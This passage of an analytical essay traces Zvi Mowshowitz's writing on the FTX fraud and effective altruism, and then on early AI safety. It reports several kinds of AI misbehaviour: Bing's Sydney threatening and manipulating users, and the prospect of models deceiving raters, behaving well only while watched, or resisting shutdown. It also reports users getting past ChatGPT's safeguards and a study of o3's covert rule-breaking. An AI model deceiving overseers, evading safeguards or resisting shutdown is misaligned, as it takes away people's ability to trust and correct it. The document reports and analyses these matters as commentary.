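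Bankman-Fried argued on appeal that the jury should have heard evidence that his investments were sound and that people would get their money back. The appeals court rejected this argument in June 2026. ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026) reported the court's view that he defrauded customers as soon as he moved their money to Alameda, no matter how strongly he believed he could return it.

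He applied for a presidential pardon the same week, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026). In September he asked the Supreme Court to review the conviction and an order to forfeit $11.02 billion. The forfeiture is separate from the payments to creditors. The government's reply was due on 16 November, according to EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried’s $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026).

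### Who should have known

Mowshowitz disagreed with commentators who called the collapse a black swan, an event too unlikely for anyone to plan for. He thought outsiders could have known that Alameda might fail, because Bankman-Fried talked openly about taking enormous risks and many of his illiquid investments were public. Mowshowitz wrote that they could not have known with confidence that Bankman-Fried would steal from customers to prevent it, but that anyone who investigated and felt sure he wouldn't had made a mistake.

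He did not blame the venture capitalists much, since they expect most of their investments to fail and can tolerate some fraud. Professional traders had more reason to worry about an exchange that might vanish with their money, though some may have judged the profits worth the risk. He said that he too had failed to put the clues together.

Outsiders may have had less evidence than he claimed in 2022. He had included complaints from Alameda's former co-founders among the clues that people could have used at the time, but in his 2023 review he wrote that he had never heard those complaints until FTX was collapsing, and that most people he knew hadn't either.

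Mowshowitz also admitted to misreading Bankman-Fried's public assurance that customers' money was safe. He had reasoned that nobody would say this unless it was true or the whole company was a fraud, and he could not believe it was a fraud. A LessWrong commenter replied that the assurance contained no information, because the head of any exchange facing a run says the same thing. That is a good reason not to be reassured by such statements, but a false promise about where deposits are is still evidence of fraud. Mowshowitz repeated his argument in 2023.

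Other commenters argued over whether FTX was as bad as Bernie Madoff's investment fraud. One pointed out that FTT traded freely and that, without the run, FTX might have sold its tokens slowly and covered its debts. Another replied that Madoff could have sold a few of his hairs for $1,000 each and valued the rest in the billions. The first commenter conceded that nobody could sell billions of dollars' worth of FTT at once, but insisted that the token had a real market. Under the appeals court's reasoning, the dispute doesn't affect guilt, because planning to put the money back is no defence.

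### Effective altruism and its lost money

Bankman-Fried went into trading to earn money for effective altruism, the movement that tries to do the most good with given resources, and most of Alameda's first employees belonged to the movement. Mowshowitz blamed what he called naive utilitarianism, which means adding up the expected benefits of each action and ignoring ordinary rules against lying and stealing.

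Bankman-Fried took the adding up very literally. He told the economist Tyler Cowen that he would accept a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the world's value and a 49% chance of destroying it, and would keep accepting it. Each round raises the expected value by 2%, so someone who looks only at expected value never stops. After ten rounds the expected value is 1.02^10, or about 1.22 times the original, but the chance that anything survives is 0.51^10, or about 0.1%.

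Mowshowitz answered that good ends do not justify such means, and that people who think they do will find that "the means change your ends". He called FTX "rather strong evidence" that something was deeply wrong with utilitarianism in practice. A commenter objected that this confuses a theory with the people applying it. That objection fits Mowshowitz's own statement that Bankman-Fried's gambles were bad even as expected-value calculations. But his claim was about what happens when people try to live by the theory, and one spectacular case can't show how often that goes wrong.

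Mowshowitz was also hard on the movement's leaders. The philosopher Will MacAskill, who had encouraged Bankman-Fried to earn money to give it away, wrote that he was outraged and had always opposed this kind of reasoning. Mowshowitz thought MacAskill should ask whether his teaching had helped cause the fraud, whatever his books said. A statement that fraud in the service of effective altruism is unacceptable became the forum's most popular post, but Mowshowitz wished it had said that fraud is always unacceptable.

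The FTX Future Fund, which made grants for long-term causes including AI safety, had planned to give away at least $100 million in 2022. Its whole team resigned on 10 November and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many grants it had promised. AI safety groups lost that money and one of their two largest funders. Holden Karnofsky, co-chief executive of the other, Open Philanthropy, said it would have to raise its bar for grants because more projects would now be competing for them.

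Grants already paid were also at risk, because a bankrupt company's administrators can try to recover payments from the 90 days before it filed, and in some cases from the last two years. Mowshowitz advised people to keep money for work they had already done. If they had not yet done the work, he would still wait for a legal demand before returning the money, unless he had good reason to think it would reach the victims, because anyone who returned it informally might have to pay twice. He nevertheless planned to return or donate the $1,000 he had won in a contest for criticism of effective altruism, because his entry had criticised a contest funded by FTX without mentioning any of FTX's problems.

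The legal risk was real. Effective Ventures, the charity behind several of the movement's organisations, later paid the FTX estate $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022. Mowshowitz's doubts about where returned money would go now look too strong, since the estate later repaid customers.

### Hoffman's objection

Benjamin Ross Hoffman (2022) responded to the post in *It is immoral to condemn the player but decline to investigate*, arguing that FTX's fraud was normal for crypto and a product of the financial system working as usual. In his view, FTX grew as other financial firms do, by promising more than it had, and weak regulation let crypto firms go further, often into outright fraud. He thought a random audit of institutions run by people who looked as respectable as Bankman-Fried would find similar behaviour, so investigating only him would give everyone else permission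 to continue.

Besides Bankman-Fried, Mowshowitz had criticised the lenders who accepted FTT as collateral, *The New York Times* for its gentle coverage, and leading effective altruists. He wrote that blaming the culprits does not let those who created the conditions "off the hook". But he treated most of these as separate failures of judgement, while Hoffman saw one system that rewards people for borrowing more than they can repay.

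Hoffman cited no audits to support his prediction, and the best available witness gave evidence against it. John Ray, who took over FTX in bankruptcy and had earlier overseen the liquidation of the energy company Enron, wrote that he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls". Hoffman's view of crypto has more support. Binance pleaded guilty in 2023 to breaking US money-laundering and sanctions laws, though not to taking customers' deposits.

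### A second look in 2023

In 2022, after Bankman-Fried told a journalist that much of his talk about ethics was for show, Mowshowitz wrote that Bankman-Fried's whole ethical persona was a lie, except perhaps for the utilitarianism. By the time he reviewed *Going Infinite*, Mowshowitz had come to believe that the utilitarianism was real. In 2018 Alameda had donated $1.5 million while it was short of cash and borrowing at 50% interest, and he reasoned that a pure fraudster would have given away only enough to look convincing.

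He now put more of the blame on MacAskill, who in his view had given a bored and very clever young man a single number to maximise. He compared the result to an AI with a badly chosen goal, whose behaviour is tolerable at first but departs further from what people want as it gains power. He expected similar disasters among other talented recruits unless the movement changed what it taught them.

In the same review, Mowshowitz also described Bankman-Fried as a manipulative, remorseless liar, with traits that he thought should have been easy to recognise. This weakens part of the argument, because the more of the fraud those traits explain, the less MacAskill's advice explains, and the less reason there is to expect similar fraud from recruits who don't share them.

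## From the ChatGPT release to the first numbered AI post

Mowshowitz was writing about AI before ChatGPT existed. In June 2022, anonymous readers paid him to respond to *AGI Ruin* (2022), in which LessWrong founder Eliezer Yudkowsky listed his reasons for expecting artificial general intelligence (AGI) to kill everyone. AGI usually means an AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can.

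Nobody had commissioned a post from Mowshowitz before, and he doubted that his thoughts were worth paying for. In *On AGI Ruin*, he warned readers that he did not work in AI safety, lacked technical knowledge of the field and was bound to get many things wrong.

### The reply to Yudkowsky

He condensed the essay into ten points that form one argument. A powerful AGI with the wrong goals kills everyone, so nobody gets to learn from a failed attempt. Safety methods that work on weak systems stop working on powerful ones. Holding back doesn't help, because five more groups will be able to build a dangerous AGI within two years of the first. The only way out is what Yudkowsky calls a pivotal act, a single action that stops anyone else from building one, but carrying it out also takes a powerful AGI. People therefore have to solve the problem quickly and on the first attempt, and nobody has a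 workable plan.

Mowshowitz fully accepted half of the ten points, including the claim that most attempts to make AI safe had ended up making it more capable. He was least convinced by the two-year limit. He thought a leading group might have an insight that others miss, or skills they can't copy. As a general example, he pointed to discoveries that anyone could have made years earlier. Even thieves who stole the code would need to know how to use it. The limit matters because he thought ordinary human effort could probably solve the problem given a century and unlimited retries.

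OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and its rivals Google, Anthropic and Meta all had comparable models within a year and a half. This quick catch-up favours Yudkowsky, but only indirectly, because Mowshowitz had already granted that groups tend to finish close together when progress is incremental. He doubted whether AGI would come that way.

Mowshowitz also questioned a step in Yudkowsky's argument that matters for the later dispute over ChatGPT. People who rate an AI's answers make systematic mistakes, and Yudkowsky argued that an AI that perfectly maximised their ratings would kill them. Mowshowitz instead expected it to tell people what they want to hear, much as politicians do, and thought that he or Yudkowsky could probably carry out a pivotal act with it. But he was assuming an AI that treats each answer separately and doesn't plan ahead for better ratings.

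Yudkowsky argued that an AI pursuing almost any goal will resist being shut down, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Mowshowitz agreed that this is the natural tendency. But he pointed out that some people accept losing power because they care more about preserving the procedure that removes them than about staying in power, and that an AI might have similar priorities. He conceded that people tend to abandon such procedures when the stakes are high enough, and he expected current methods to fail on an AGI.

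He wrote that the chance of disaster would be unacceptable even if all of these doubts were right, and that they mostly did not change what people needed to do.

### An argument over Diplomacy

In November 2022 Meta announced Cicero, an AI that played the board game Diplomacy at a human level in fast online games. In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and then move simultaneously, and they don't have to keep their promises.

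In *On the Diplomacy AI* (2022), Mowshowitz attributed much of Cicero's success to the format. Turns lasted five minutes, which is very little time for a person to negotiate with six others but plenty for a program. Opponents did not know which player was the bot, so they could not exploit its habit of not punishing betrayals. He called its strategic engine "mediocre at tactics and lousy at strategy", based on a video of one game between a person and six bots.

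One of Cicero's builders, almost certainly Noam Brown, objected in the comments. The commenter had come third in that year's North American championship, and *Tanya Gill Takes Dipcon* (Hood, 2022) lists Brown in third place. He wrote that expert players considered the bot's tactics extremely strong. A related bot that played without dialogue had also won a 200-game tournament against people who knew that each game included one bot.

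The two argued at length over one French move. Mowshowitz wanted France to ship an army to England instead of fighting for Belgium, but admitted he had played only one tournament game. The builder consulted an expert, who called sending the army to England reasonable but preferred fighting for Belgium. When the builder asked for a correction, Mowshowitz added the objections in several places and directed readers to the comments.

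Mowshowitz also played a few turns against some bots and thought he saw the same patterns. This was a poor test, because the builder had told him that the site's bots for the full seven-player game came from another lab and dated from 2019.

In his review of the year, Zvi wrote that he hadn't retracted the criticism as such, but had probably held Cicero to too high a standard. He suggested that he might once have been among the best tactical players in the world, which is hard to believe given how little he had played against experts. In 2024, researchers who tested Cicero against people found that it consistently outplayed them and relied more on strategy than on persuasion, which is nearly the reverse of his account. The copy of his post on GreaterWrong, a mirror of LessWrong, doesn't include the amendments.

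### The dispute over RLHF

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and in early December Mowshowitz reported in a post that users had got past its safeguards within a day. OpenAI had built those safeguards mainly with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training then makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer.

One LessWrong commenter explained why this might leave a model's abilities intact. To predict text from all over the internet, a model learns general abilities that draw on many parts of its network. Training it not to use an ability in some situation can work by adding a small patch for that situation, which is much easier to find than a change that removes the ability. An unusual request may then fail to trigger the patch. The commenter admitted that nobody could see inside a network well enough to check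 this.

Others thought the main problem was too little feedback. People had made about 20,000 comparisons between answers for one OpenAI model, whereas GPT-3 was originally trained on about 300 billion words and word fragments. A commenter guessed that a hundred times more feedback, carefully collected, would be plenty to teach models to express uncertainty properly. On this view, the failures should diminish as companies spend more on feedback. If training mostly adds patches, however, spending more will fix the known failures and leave others for users to find.

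At the end of the year Zvi went much further, writing that RLHF "won't work when it matters" and never will. He gave his reasons two months later in *AI #1*, the first of his numbered round-ups. He wrote that RLHF is good at producing answers that raters like but not so good at controlling how a model works inside. He expected a sufficiently intelligent model to end up lying to its raters and fooling them. This is compatible with his milder view in June, which was about an AI that flatters its raters without planning ahead.

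Another LessWrong commenter disputed Yudkowsky's suggestion that nobody at OpenAI was creative enough to find the weaknesses that users found at once. He thought the company almost certainly knew about them, since it had publicly warned that the model would sometimes follow harmful instructions. He also defended the release, arguing that most of the information was easy to find elsewhere and that a visible failure would encourage researchers to work on the problem. He warned that AI companies would take critics' larger worries less seriously if the critics misjudged what the companies knew.

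That is a good answer to the charge of incompetence, but not to the criticism of RLHF. The same commenter wrote that OpenAI had no working strategy and that AI companies were on course to run a large risk of catastrophe.

Scott Alexander also concluded that the leading companies could not control their AIs, but he expected OpenAI to solve its immediate public relations problem. He cited Redwood Research, a safety group that had needed about 6,000 examples of bad answers to halve one model's failure rate. If every further 6,000 halved it again, 60,000 would cut it to about a thousandth of the original (0.5^10). That might be good enough for a chatbot, but not for a system in which a single failure is a disaster. Alexander added that a clever AI could behave well while people were watching and wait for a chance to misbehave.

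He hoped the first serious failures would be small enough for companies to learn from. In *AI #1*, Mowshowitz hoped for something similar but feared that companies would respond with superficial fixes that hid later warnings.

Evidence from 2025 supports a weaker version of his claim. That December, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that its testers had bypassed the safeguards of every model they tried. But doing so was getting harder. One model took them more than seven hours, compared with ten minutes for another released six months earlier.

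OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, had reported in September that extra training cut covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% of test cases to 0.4%. The training also made the model more likely to recognise a test, which may explain part of the improvement. Training a model's outputs changes how it behaves, but in 2026 developers still had no method that made models reliably safe. Mowshowitz's "ever" refers to AIs that can outwit their trainers, whose good behaviour in a test would not show whether the training had worked.

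### From one compilation to the next

Zvi had written the ChatGPT post because the reports were interesting, scattered and likely to vanish, and he bet that nobody else would collect them. The post took relatively little work, readers found it useful, and it left a permanent record, so he decided to write more compilation posts and to look for posts that ought to exist but that nobody else would write.

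Three more AI posts followed that winter. "Next Level Seinfeld" was named after the American sitcom. In "Escape Velocity From Bullshit Jobs" he asked whether AI would free people from pointless work or whether institutions would invent more of it. He also reviewed *Megan*, a horror film about a robot doll that kills to protect the girl in its care.

In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. Users soon learned its internal name, Sydney, and posted strange conversations with it. When one user asked where to see the new *Avatar* film, the chatbot claimed that the year was still 2022 and that the user had not been "a good user". It told a man who had published its instructions that its rules mattered more than not harming him. It declared its love for a *New York Times* reporter and kept telling him that he was unhappily married. It compared an Associated Press reporter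 to Hitler and accused the reporter of involvement in a 1990s murder.

Mowshowitz collected these examples in *AI #1* but did not treat them as evidence of what the chatbot wanted. A language model predicts likely text, so a leading question tends to get a matching answer. When the *Times* reporter asked for the names of junior employees on the project, the chatbot named Alice Smith, Bob Jones and Carol Lee. Mowshowitz also quoted the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, who argued that a model can produce a threat without a plan to carry it out. Text that caused harm, or that the model had optimised to cause harm, would be better evidence of bad intent.

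Microsoft responded by limiting users to five messages per conversation and 50 per day, and by restricting what the chatbot could write about itself. Mowshowitz thought the five-message limit would prevent the strangest exchanges but make the product worse for research. He was more bothered by the chatbot's factual errors, which one test had found in seven of 15 answers about recent news.

### Gwern's guess

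To explain the behaviour, Mowshowitz quoted a long comment by Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI. Gwern guessed that Sydney was a version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, and that Microsoft had hurriedly trained it on sample conversations without RLHF.

Gwern argued that the two and a half months since ChatGPT's release were too short for Microsoft to build its own RLHF system and fit it into a search engine, and he doubted that OpenAI would share its valuable feedback data. Sydney also repeated itself, as models without RLHF often do, and a conversation that went wrong kept getting worse, whereas ChatGPT tended to return to normal. Because Sydney could search the web, a question about it might lead it to read news stories about its own worst moments and imitate them.

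Mowshowitz thought this was the most likely explanation. On 14 March, the day OpenAI released GPT-4, Microsoft confirmed that Bing had been running on it. This showed that Gwern was right about the model, but not whether he was right about how Microsoft had trained it. If he was, the episode is evidence in favour of RLHF, at least for everyday use, because ChatGPT was trained with it and behaved far better.

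### The limits of the first issue

Mowshowitz set out what *AI #1* would leave out. He mostly excluded anything more than a week old, technical work, and proposals for making AI safer. He would not speculate about how AGI might arrive or tell readers what they could do about it. He also described himself as "an amateur here the same way I am one everywhere else", and said the speed premium left little time for experts to check a draft. (He was too modest about "everywhere else", given his years as a trader.)

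He did not keep to all of these limits. In a section near the end, which he asked readers not to focus on, he advised them not to work on making AI more capable, and to improve the world in other ways so that people could think more clearly about the danger.

He also claimed to know some fairly easy ways to greatly reduce the chatbot's factual errors, but would not describe them. He reasoned that publishing them would speed up AI and increase the danger if they worked, and that they were useless if they didn't. This is consistent with his views, but readers cannot check the claim.

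He wrote that Microsoft's share price fell from $272 to $258 in the week of the bad publicity and called this a 4% drop, but it is just over 5%. He disclosed that he owned shares in both Microsoft and Google, though he had made no similar disclosure about Bankman-Fried three months earlier.

In the longest part of his own argument, he restated the case for expecting disaster, with fewer reservations than in June. He compared building a safe AGI to landing a rocket on the moon without knowing how to aim. He wrote that safe designs are a vanishingly small part of all possible designs.

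That last point is weaker than it seems, because developers don't pick an AI at random from all possible designs. They use training to aim for a particular kind, however crudely. The real disagreement is about how accurate the aim has to be and whether people would get a second try. Mowshowitz thought the aim had to be nearly perfect the first time, but he wrote that he lacked the space and skill to justify this fully and referred readers to Yudkowsky and others.

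He thought the Bing episode had sped up a race between companies, which he called a "deeply horrendous" development. But it had also frightened many people while AI was still too weak to do much damage, so he thought it might serve as a useful warning.

### A new weekly digest

*AI #1* came out two days before the last Covid post and had much the same format. Mowshowitz again told readers to skip to whatever interested them. He explained more than he had in the Covid posts so that people who had never read LessWrong could follow.

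The big difference is that *AI #1* has no forecast for readers to check a week later. AI had no weekly count to predict, and Mowshowitz did not give dated probabilities instead, as he had for Ukraine. His most important claims, which were about AGI, had no deadline.

One reader welcomed the post but said essays like it were hard to share with friends who found the idea of AI killing people absurd. The reader wanted an AI newsletter like the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina's on Covid, which gave up some detail and precision but changed minds.

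Mowshowitz kept the long format. The series became weekly, and two headings from the first issue, "They Took Our Jobs" and "In Other AI News", appeared regularly. He published the hundredth AI # post in January 2025.
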